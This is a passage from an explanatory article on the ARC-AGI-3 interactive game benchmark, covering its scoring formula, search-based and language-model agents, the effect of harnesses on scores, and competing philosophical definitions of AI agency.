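| 4 | 30 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.43 and the weights to 15, so the score for the game is about 30%. The cap of $10/15$, or 67%, has no effect here. If the agent had beaten the baseline by 15% on all four finished levels, the cap would have reduced its score from 88% to 67%.

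The paper's text gives 115% as the maximum score for a level, but its formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which allows 132%. With a maximum of 115%, the example would score 28%. The paper also sets $n = 5$, although it requires at least six levels per game.

Very different play can produce the same score, and an agent that finishes a game can score lower than one that doesn't. In a five-level game, an agent that completes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three levels but never completes the fourth scores 40%.

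To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the baseline on a level. Any level the agent finishes therefore scores at least 4%, as does any game in which it finishes every level.

### Winning by systematic search

ARC Prize tested the format in July and August 2025 with three public and three hidden games. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports these results, among others, for agents submitted by outside developers. The scores use an early version of the formula and preliminary human data, so they aren't comparable with later scores.

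| Agent | Method | Levels finished | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the frame | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Blind Squirrel | Graph of visited states, with a small learned network | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Graph of visited states, no training | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |

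The last of these is Rudakov and colleagues' agent. It doesn't learn, form hypotheses or have any idea of the goal. It works as follows:

1. Divide the frame into connected areas of a single colour, and ignore anything that looks like a status bar.
2. Sort the areas into five priority groups according to how much they look like buttons or objects.
3. Give the frame a code that identifies it, and add it to a graph in which each link records where an action led.
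4. Try an untested high-priority action. If the current frame has none, go to the nearest known frame that does.
5. When no high-priority actions remain anywhere within reach, move on to the next group.

In Rudakov and colleagues' own eight-hour runs, this method finished a median of 30 of the 52 levels. In the official test, it finished 12 hidden levels, compared with a median of 16 in their runs, because a bug made it repeat actions that restarted the level. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it finished 19 levels in total, while random play finished nine. On the hidden games, random play finished six levels and Fluxonian, which used GPT-4.1, finished five.

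The graph method finished all nine levels of one hidden game, as66, in each of five runs, using roughly 9,000 actions. So an agent can complete a whole game without understanding it, which makes the number of levels finished weak evidence of understanding.

Action counts show much of the difference. On level 6 of the game vc33, the graph method needed a median of about 69,000 actions, while *ARC-AGI-3* gives about 50 as typical for that level. Under the current formula, that would earn about 0.00005% of the level's credit, and ARC Prize would have stopped the run long before the end. Fluxonian outscored the graph method in the preview, despite completing fewer than half as many levels, because it used far fewer actions. But search isn't always slow. The graph method finished the first two levels of vc33 in medians of nine and seven actions, so a good score on a few easy levels proves little.

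StochasticGoose, the winner, learned while it played. It used a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, to predict which actions would change the frame, and tried those first. This avoided many useless actions, especially in games with 4,096 squares to click on. On vc33, it still made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned where clicking worked. The network also predicted only whether something would change, so it couldn't distinguish an action that undid the player's progress from one that won the level.

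Rudakov and colleagues' graph stores more detail, because it records the result of every action the agent has tried. But it can't predict the result of an action the agent hasn't tried, and it works only if the same action in the same frame always has the same result. In the maze with a timed door, pushing against the shut door fails after one move and works after another, although the two frames look identical. The method would mark the push as tested and might never try it again.

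After the preview, the designers tested new games with up to a million random actions and rejected those in which random play got past the early levels. They generally limited the chance of winning a level at random to 1 in 10,000, but accepted occasional luck on opening levels. A random player wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

The formula doesn't count reasoning or running code, so an agent like Schema can try thousands of moves inside its own program without penalty before it makes one in the game. This search finds the right moves only if the program predicts the game well enough, so an agent that scores well this way has shown that it can predict the game, which the graph method hasn't.

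### From 0.50% to 100%

According to the April 2026 version of the paper, the best score on the hidden games at launch was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. An agent that matched the baseline on the first level of a six-level game and completed no others would score 4.8% for that game. Doing this in only about six of the 55 games, and completing no levels in the rest, would be enough to average 0.50%.

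The next models did little better. ARC Prize measured 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Then the best score rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on hidden games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
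| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Opus 4.8 interpreted the games as objects and systems rather than pictures, but still committed to a wrong subgoal after some early success, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By contrast, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 also translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

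Models from several developers had scored above 97% by November. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October. Its November scores are 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2. The table has one ARC-AGI-3 column and doesn't separate results by harness, so it's unclear which of Astra's two scores these should be compared with. The benchmark can no longer rank the strongest models reliably, because a game's score can't go above 100% however few actions a model uses.

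A model can get a perfect score without matching the human baseline on every level, because a small lead on some levels can make up for a small deficit on others. ARC Prize found that Astra, at maximum reasoning effort on the more favourable harness, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. It now finds that once a frontier model understands the mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

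Action efficiency measures how much experience an agent needs, but not the cost of its thinking. Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if spread evenly over 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game finished.

ARC Prize's 2026 competition tests much smaller systems. Entrants must publish their code, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* bars internet access during the test, which rules out models that run only on their developers' servers. The first agent to score 100% wins $700,000. ARC Prize announced the winners of the first interim prize, which closed in June, and described their methods but gave no scores.

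All three winners used language models with 27 to 31 billion parameters. The first-place agent, from Tufa Labs, plays by writing and running Python, and keeps only its recent history in context. Its developers found that hand-made tools made it worse. The third-place developer reported that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones, which supports ARC Prize's decision to leave public-game results off its leaderboard.

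### Two harnesses for the same model

The Standard harness gives a model no tools and a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model's whole reply carries over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes, but its hidden reasoning does not. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and, when the conversation becomes too long, replaces older material with a shorter version (compaction).

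OpenAI had argued for both settings in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. In the official harness, the model had to work out the game again after every action, because it had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square, the conversation could hold at most about 42 frames, too few for a level that takes a person 50 actions.

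With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in this result, since the settings are features of its own product. But ARC Prize found an even larger difference when it tested Astra itself, on the hidden games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
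|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. Reasoning effort made almost no difference on the Provider Adapter harness, where the model could keep its earlier work. It made a large difference on the Standard harness, but more effort did not always raise the score, since Astra scored twice as high with no effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning thinks in its reply, which carries over, while a model with low effort thinks briefly in private and then loses the result.

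Astra's best Standard result depended on good notes. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, so that a few characters recorded which parts of a mechanism to extend or shorten, and in what order. It also noted the turn number, the player's position and facing direction, and whether the player was carrying anything.

Astra scores 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, using the same weights. The adapter adds no knowledge of the games and no tools for solving them. Astra can evidently work these games out, but on the Standard harness it loses part of that work between moves. The Standard score therefore measures both solving the game and taking good notes, while the Provider Adapter mostly removes the need for notes.

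ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every developer's model alike, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. Equal treatment makes the harness the better choice for comparing models. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because it preserves a model's reasoning between moves and the human testers could remember theirs. But ARC Prize can't see the preserved reasoning, so outsiders can't check what the model is relying on.

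Keeping the reasoning isn't enough to produce a high score. Sol had the same two kinds of help when it scored 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Most of the improvement from Sol to Astra therefore seems to come from the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

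A harness can also contain strategies for particular games, in which case a high score partly reflects the work of the people who designed it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that Duke University researchers developed using three public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The TR87 result shows that the model could read the frames and use the controls well enough to play. The BP35 result shows that such a harness may help little with a game that its strategies don't fit.

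Schema gives the model general tools rather than hints about particular games, but these tools still raise scores substantially. Zeng and colleagues report that four model configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2% on the public games in the basic harness, and between 86.1% and 99.2% in Schema. These public-game scores aren't comparable with Astra's 99.9%, because the hidden games are harder.

### Static and interactive scores side by side

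Models that did well on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles could still fail almost completely at ARC-AGI-3. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with ARC-AGI-2 scores from two compilations, IntuitionLabs for the March models and AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI* for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash's ARC-AGI-3 score also comes from AnotherWrapper.

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
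|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 69–75% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 77.1% | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | July | 88.3% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 89.2% | 10.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
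| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Scoring explains part of the March gap. ARC-AGI-2 gives full credit for a correct answer however long the model took to find it, while ARC-AGI-3 deducts credit for every extra action. But a more lenient formula wouldn't have closed the gap. An agent that finished every level at the slowest pace allowed would have scored 4%, so models that scored 0.5% or less must have left most levels unfinished.

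The harness probably explains more of the gap. The March models had to play without their earlier reasoning, which isn't a problem on a static puzzle because the whole problem stays in view. Nobody has published scores for those models on the Provider Adapter harness, so the size of this effect is unknown. Sol's improvement suggests that the harness could have raised their scores substantially, but still left them far below their ARC-AGI-2 scores.

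Familiarity with the puzzle format may also have widened the gap. ARC Prize suspects that developers' training data contained many puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 and 2 format, which would raise the static scores. Since ARC-AGI-3's release, developers have been able to generate many similar games and train on them, a risk the paper describes. This might explain some of the rise after March, although the hidden games' different mechanics make them harder to prepare for in this way.

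The later results show that language models that solve static puzzles can also learn an unfamiliar game, although the March scores could have been interpreted as evidence that they can't. Every model in the table that scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 also scores above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. Reaching these scores took about six months.

For weaker models, static and interactive scores still differ widely. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, solved more static puzzles in November than Gemini 3.1 Pro had in March, but scored only 2.55% on the interactive games. Among strong models, too, the static score is a poor predictor of the interactive score. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are within a point of each other on ARC-AGI-2, but Opus 5 scored about three times as high on ARC-AGI-3. Argon is only three points ahead of Opus 5 on the static test but 67 points ahead on the interactive one,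 though a difference in harness may explain part of the interactive gap.

No language model in the table does well on the games and badly on the puzzles. This could be because the games require the same kind of rule-finding as the puzzles, plus exploration, memory and planning, or because both scores rise with a model's general ability, at different rates. Outside language models, a system can succeed at a game without being able to do the puzzles. Rudakov and colleagues' graph method finished a whole game but couldn't attempt an ARC-AGI-2 task, because it has no way to work out a rule from example pairs.

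### Other interactive benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 games are entirely predictable and have a definite end, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Other benchmarks differ in what the agent can know in advance, what feedback it gets and what counts as success. Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the two newest, DiG-bench and MazeBench, both from 2026. Warrier and colleagues built AutumnBench, a set of grid worlds, to test world models.

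| Benchmark | What is unfamiliar | Feedback | Basis of the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Controls, rules and goal | The next level begins | Levels finished and actions used, relative to first-time players | GPT-6.2: 100.00% |
| DiG-bench | Rules and win conditions of text games | Answers to the agent's queries, and lives lost | Games won | GPT-6 Astra, basic harness, maximum effort: 19 of 21 public games |
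| MazeBench | How the maze works | Gems found | Gems collected | GPT-6 Astra in Schema: level with the median of the top 50 human players |
| AutumnBench | Rules of a grid world | None while exploring | Later tests of prediction, change detection and planning | People ahead of five 2025 models in all 43 worlds |

DiG-bench penalizes mistakes. In one game, the agent first tests strings of its choice against a hidden rule. It then classifies new strings and loses one of a small number of lives for each wrong answer. An agent that guesses early will lose, even if guessing uses few actions. Zeng and colleagues cite the developers' report that the best model tested won 71.4% of the games overall but only 40% in the two hardest of seven tiers. At least one person solved each game on a first attempt.

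The games come as short strings of text, so perception and long frames are much less of a problem than in ARC-AGI-3. The harness still affects the score. At maximum effort, Astra won 66.7% of the public games in the two hardest tiers with a basic harness and all of them with Schema.

MazeBench tests whether an agent can keep using what it has learned over tens of thousands of actions, far more than a typical ARC-AGI-3 level takes. Its human reference is also much more demanding, because it is the median of the 50 best players rather than the median of a few first-time testers. A headline might still use "human level" for matching either one.

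AutumnBench comes closest to testing an agent's world model directly, because it scores only the tasks after exploration. An agent that finds a winning sequence by chance gains nothing unless it also learned something that helps with those tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests the world model less directly, by having later levels reuse the mechanics of earlier ones.

Commercial games are a weaker test of learning from scratch, because a model may already know them from its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a much longer game than any in ARC-AGI-3, when its official ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.8%. Guides to Pokémon are easy to find online, and the successful run used a different harness, so the comparison can't separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of memory. Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which Sol completed a randomised daily challenge, is somewhat better evidence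 because it came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But it is a sequel, so Sol could still have started with a good idea of the rules.

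## Definitions of agency

In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever chooses the actions, so even a program that presses keys at random in an ARC-AGI-3 game counts as one. Philosophers and some AI researchers require more, but they disagree about what. One of their definitions can be applied using only a record of what a system did, while another depends on how the system learned to do it. People who agree on all the facts about a system can therefore still disagree about whether it is an agent.

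### Goals as explanations

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can explain the same system in several ways. Under the physical stance, they predict its behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. Under the intentional stance, they predict its behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires (Dennett, quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, *Agents and Devices*, 2018). On this account, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is a useful way to predict its behaviour.

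The intentional stance doesn't help with a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". Orseau and colleagues contrast the thermostat with the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves fairly well. The intentional stance is therefore useful for this network, even though the network only reacts to the current position when used without the program's search.

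HRM might also qualify as an agent under the intentional stance, as a system that wants a valid Sudoku grid. This stance predicts HRM's behaviour well on the hard puzzles it solves but badly on some easy ones. Ren and Liu found that HRM sometimes fails to complete a Sudoku missing a single digit, which a system that wanted a valid grid should complete easily.

Critics usually object that Dennett's account counts too many things as agents. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Behaviour also doesn't identify a unique goal, because any behaviour is optimal for a reward function that always gives zero.

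*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a long dispute over whether thermostats are agents or only behave as if they were, and argues that "as-if" agency is worth studying whichever side is right. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional and questions whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in principle.

### Comparing an agent with a device

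Orseau and colleagues replace "useful" with a probability. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. An observer who starts out undecided between the two compares how well each predicts the system's outputs $y$ given its inputs $x$:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the outputs averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and $M_d$ is the average over all the devices.

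Suppose a walker in an open room moves right five times, toward a goal on the right. The agent hypothesis gives a move toward the goal probability 0.9, which allows for occasional mistakes. A device that picks among four directions at random gives each move probability 0.25. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.9^5}{0.25^5} \approx \frac{0.590}{0.00098} \approx 605,$$

so an undecided observer should now be 99.8% confident that the walker is an agent.

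That confidence depends on having a poor rival hypothesis. If the rival is a device that always moves right, the five moves have probability 1 under it, so the ratio falls to 0.59, slightly in the device's favour. If the device also slips 10% of the time, the ratio is exactly 1 and the moves don't favour either hypothesis.

The observer may have thought of "always right" only after seeing the moves. Averaging over hypotheses corrects for this. With four possible goals, one in each direction, and four devices that each keep to one direction, the scores for agent and device are both divided by four, so their ratio doesn't change. If "always right" is instead one of 1,000 equally likely devices and the only one that fits, the device hypothesis scores 0.001 against $0.590/4 \approx 0.15$ for the agent hypothesis, which leads by nearly 150 to 1. The answer therefore depends on which devices the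 observer considered in advance and how plausible each one seemed.

We can distinguish the agent from the slipping device by moving the goal, but not by observing more of the same movement. Suppose the goal is now at the top of the room and the walker goes up five times. Each move again has probability 0.9 under the agent hypothesis, but only one third of 0.1 under the device hypothesis. The likelihood ratio for these five moves is $27^5$, or about 14 million, in favor of the agent.

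Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with four coloured balloons as possible goals. Their devices responded only to their last move and what was in front of them. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, as was one that turned whenever it met a wall. A path straight to a balloon was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. A clumsy path that took 66 steps instead of 36 favoured the agent hypothesis even more strongly, because it was harder for a simple device to reach the balloon.

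Two other results show how much the choice of hypotheses matters. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course to another, the method favored the device explanation if agents had to keep one goal throughout, and the agent explanation if they could switch. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device, although neither explanation fit the path well. The method only compares the two explanations, so a high probability for one may just mean that the other fit worse.

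A richer set of devices causes a different difficulty. A set of all possible programs includes programs that plan toward goals. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most a fixed length to the description, the length of a program that interprets agents. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this effect.

### Changing what actions do

The method also considers only what the system actually did. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this can classify something as an agent because of a lucky accident. For example, a rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

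Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and going left with probability 0.30. The experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times in ten and give the mouse enough trials to notice. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. It should also switch if they leave the cheese alone and change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A device that always goes right does neither.

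A further experiment tests whether the mouse wants to reach a position for its own sake or only as a means to cheese. The experimenters make the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that cares only about cheese then stops adjusting to the ice, whereas one that likes the right-hand square for its own sake keeps adjusting. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to label each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove the labels correct under several assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to a change and learn of it beforehand.

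The definition excludes many systems that most people in the field call agents. A thermostat isn't an agent under this definition because it would behave the same way if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning are also excluded once their weights are fixed. For example, HRM-Agent's training does not prepare it to detect that "left" and "right" have been swapped in its mazes and adjust its actions.

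Kenton and colleagues reply that such systems get their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since they would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. The process that trained the policy is also an agent. By this reasoning HRM-Agent meets the definition, but HRM probably does too. If the answer key had a 7 wherever it now has a 3, training would produce a network that writes 7s there. Once the creation process counts, the definition no longer clearly separates a network that acts in a maze from one that fills in a grid.

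A network's policy can change, however, while its weights stay fixed. The networks that Duan and colleagues trained with RL² keep the same weights on a new bandit problem but change their choices as they receive rewards. By Kenton and colleagues' test, such a network can qualify as an agent without counting its creators as part of the system.

### A history of learning from consequences

Under Butlin's (2022) account, HRM-Agent and HRM are classified differently because they learned in different ways. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that action requires learning. For example, a bird has an internal state that occurs when it sees red pellets. If eating them turns out well, the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state, and the pecking becomes an action.

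Butlin objects that Dretske's theory also counts AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as an agent. AlexNet has internal states that occur when it receives pictures of pandas, and it learned to output "panda" when in those states. But its outputs don't affect which picture comes next, so it could never learn to produce an output for its later effects.

Butlin proposes two conditions for agency. First, an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over whole episodes. Q-learning meets the second condition because it passes credit for a reward back to the earlier moves that made it possible. By this definition, HRM-Agent is an agent because it learned through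 Q-learning, but HRM is not an agent when it produces grids, because it learned to produce them through supervised learning.

Agency depends on why the system now produces its outputs, so an agent stays an agent after its training ends. Butlin directly disagrees with Kenton and colleagues on this point about HRM-Agent.

The two conditions exclude several systems that resemble agents:

- A robot that someone programmed to move efficiently through one particular maze acts instrumentally but has learned nothing.
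- A planner that receives a complete model of its environment hasn't learned either.
- A language model trained only to predict the next word never had its outputs affect its inputs during training, even though they do when it writes a long text.
- Most systems for bandit problems learn from reward, but their choices don't change the state of the environment.

The last exclusion is doubtful for a network trained with RL². The slot machines stay the same, but trying an unfamiliar one gives the network information that improves its later choices, and training rewards it for doing this.

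The hardest case for Butlin is a second network trained by supervised learning to copy what HRM-Agent does in every state. The copy makes the same moves in the same mazes, and might even have the same weights, but Butlin says that only the original is an agent. In his view, the original moves as it does because those moves led to reward, whereas for the copy that fact explains only the training data. Someone who had both networks but no record of their training could not tell which one is the agent. Butlin also accepts that the "swampman" of philosophical thought experiments, a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp and has no history of learning, would not be an agent.

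Laskin and colleagues' Algorithm Distillation is harder to classify. Their Transformer learned to imitate reinforcement learning agents as they improved, and it then used rewards to get better at new tasks. If adapting in context counts as learning, the model seems to meet both of Butlin's conditions for agency despite its supervised training.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) also allows for a more demanding kind of agency, arguing that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can do what may reasonably be called acting for reasons. A language model that searches for a plan inside its own program, as in the Schema harness, is a plausible candidate for this kind of agency.

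### Agency by degrees

A different response to borderline cases is to stop asking for a yes or no. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
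- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers built or trained it for a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Chan and colleagues compare two ways to compile a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does all of these steps itself. Chan and colleagues do not treat autonomy alone as sufficient for agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product they are making, and Chan and colleagues say that such robots have no agency.

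Chan and colleagues' list of four characteristics fits the systems in the earlier sections better than a single dividing line does, but it gives no rule for combining the characteristics. HRM scores high on underspecification, since nobody told it how to solve a Sudoku, and close to zero on directness of impact. The graph explorer acts directly on its game, but its designers specified how it searches. Without a rule for weighing these differences, the list doesn't determine which system has more agency.

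Directness of impact also depends on where people use a system. *Agency from a causal perspective* grades agents by their range of choices, their influence and their ability to adapt, and notes that a language model has far more influence if it serves millions of users than if only its developers can reach it. By such a measure, a company can increase a model's agency by releasing it, without changing its weights. That makes sense for Chan and colleagues, who want to anticipate harm, but it is less helpful for finding out what the model itself can do.

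Critics also worry that calling software an agent lets its makers avoid blame. Chan and colleagues answer that agency and responsibility are separate, and that an employer can be liable for harm an employee causes.

### Goals and intentions of one's own

In all these accounts, the goal can come from someone else. Dang and Rawlinson, not HRM-Agent, chose the reward of 1 for reaching the goal square. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) describes this as a limit of standard reinforcement learning. A designer chooses the reward, and without it most systems would learn nothing, whereas people seem to generate their own goals. "Autotelic" systems set their own goals, but in practice they pick from a limited space of possible rewards that their designers define. The paper still calls reinforcement learners agents. A definition of agency that required self-set goals would exclude HRM-Agent,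 and perhaps the autotelic systems too.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define agency without regard to where the goal comes from, but they require more of the system's internal workings. Its actions must be grounded in beliefs and desires and follow coherently from a world model, and their causes must be traceable. Wilson and colleagues present this as a minimal notion of agency, although it requires much more than a thermostat has.

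Rehak (2025) gives the strictest definition in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*. He argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision, and responsibility. He concludes that all current AI systems lack agency because people set their purposes, their behaviour is deterministic apart from randomness that developers added, and people modify them like any other tool when they do the wrong thing.

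Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representation at all conflicts with the evidence. Bush and colleagues found a plan in their Sokoban agent's latent state, and changing the plan changed where the agent went. Rehak's other requirements are harder to test. It is also unclear why a goal must come from inside. People evolved to feel hunger and did not choose it, but a person who looks for food is still acting. Rehak could reply that people can reflect on their hunger and decide not to eat, but agency would then depend on the conscious decision rather than the goal's origin. No experiment in the earlier sections tests for conscious decisions.

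### Where the agent ends

Abel and colleagues claim that agency can only be measured relative to a chosen frame of reference. They start from four conditions that most definitions share in some form: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice that the system itself does not determine.

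"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the reference frame used to judge it. The frame affects where the system's boundary lies. In an example from Niels Bohr, a person feels the way with a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on the activity. The paper also cites Kenton and colleagues, who found that identifying the source of an action depends on which variables the model includes. Attributing goals to a system requires a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones, such as those that could be attributed to a rock. Judging whether a system adapts requires deciding which changes count. A policy that turns left at one wall and right at another can be described as adapting to its input or as following one fixed rule.

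Kenton and colleagues give an example of a system that can be modeled accurately as either one agent or two. In actor-critic learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each will bring. A detailed model contains two agents with different goals, because the actor aims to choose actions the critic rates highly and the critic aims to make accurate estimates. A coarser model contains one agent that seeks reward.

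The boundary matters greatly for a language model that plays a game through a harness, and there are at least three reasonable places to draw it.

| Boundary | What lies outside | What can change from one move to the next |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Notes, tools, harness and game | Only its input, since the weights are fixed |
| The network with its memory | Tools, harness and game | Its notes and any earlier reasoning it keeps |
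| The whole system | The game | Also its programs, and plans that the harness cancels |

Kenton and colleagues' test gives different answers for the first two rows. If the game's controls change, the network alone remains the same function from text to text, but the network with its memory can record that the left key now moves it right and play differently from then on. Abel and colleagues would add that the answer for the network alone depends on whether a new response to new text counts as adaptation.

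When a prediction fails, Schema cancels the rest of the plan. This counts as the agent revising its own plan if the agent is defined as the whole system, but as outside intervention, like that of a human operator, if the agent is defined as the network alone. Since the harness can change a model's score as much as it did for GPT-6 Astra, a claim that "the model" is an agent should specify whether it means the network or the whole system.

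The boundary between agent and environment can also be drawn inside a puzzle solver. HRM's Q-head learned from reward when to stop. If we treat the Q-head as the agent and the rest of HRM as its environment, choosing "continue" brings it a new latent state, and its training passed credit back from later segments to earlier ones. This nearly meets both of Butlin's conditions. But HRM does not use the Q-head during tests, so even if it is an agent, it has no effect then.

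Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, a stronger claim than their examples support. Their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Some frames are clearly better for a given purpose. To predict what will happen when a company releases a product, one should draw the boundary around everything the company releases, including the harness. To compare two networks, one should keep the harness the same and draw the boundary around each network and its memory. Once the frame is fixed, whether the system adapts to new controls is a factual question.

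### Four systems under each account

The table below covers each system as it runs after training, including any memory and harness. None of these accounts was written about these four systems, so the verdicts come from applying each account's criteria to what the earlier sections reported.

HRM is a disputed case under the definitions of Dennett and of Orseau and colleagues, for two reasons. The description "it wants a valid grid" predicts its successes but not its odd failures, and an ordinary Sudoku-solving program is a short mechanical description that predicts many of the same outputs. The graph explorer resembles the thermostat because the mechanical description "try whatever you haven't tried" is about as simple as the goal-based description "it wants to see every frame".

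Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether the explorer is an agent depends on what its goal is. It records where each action led and uses this to change its routes, so it would move differently in a game with different controls. But it adapts in order to reach untested actions, and it does not represent winning as a goal. Butlin counts R-Max as an agent. That algorithm keeps one table of where actions lead and another of the rewards they bring. The explorer has only the first table, so it is doubtful that its learning works to increase any feedback.

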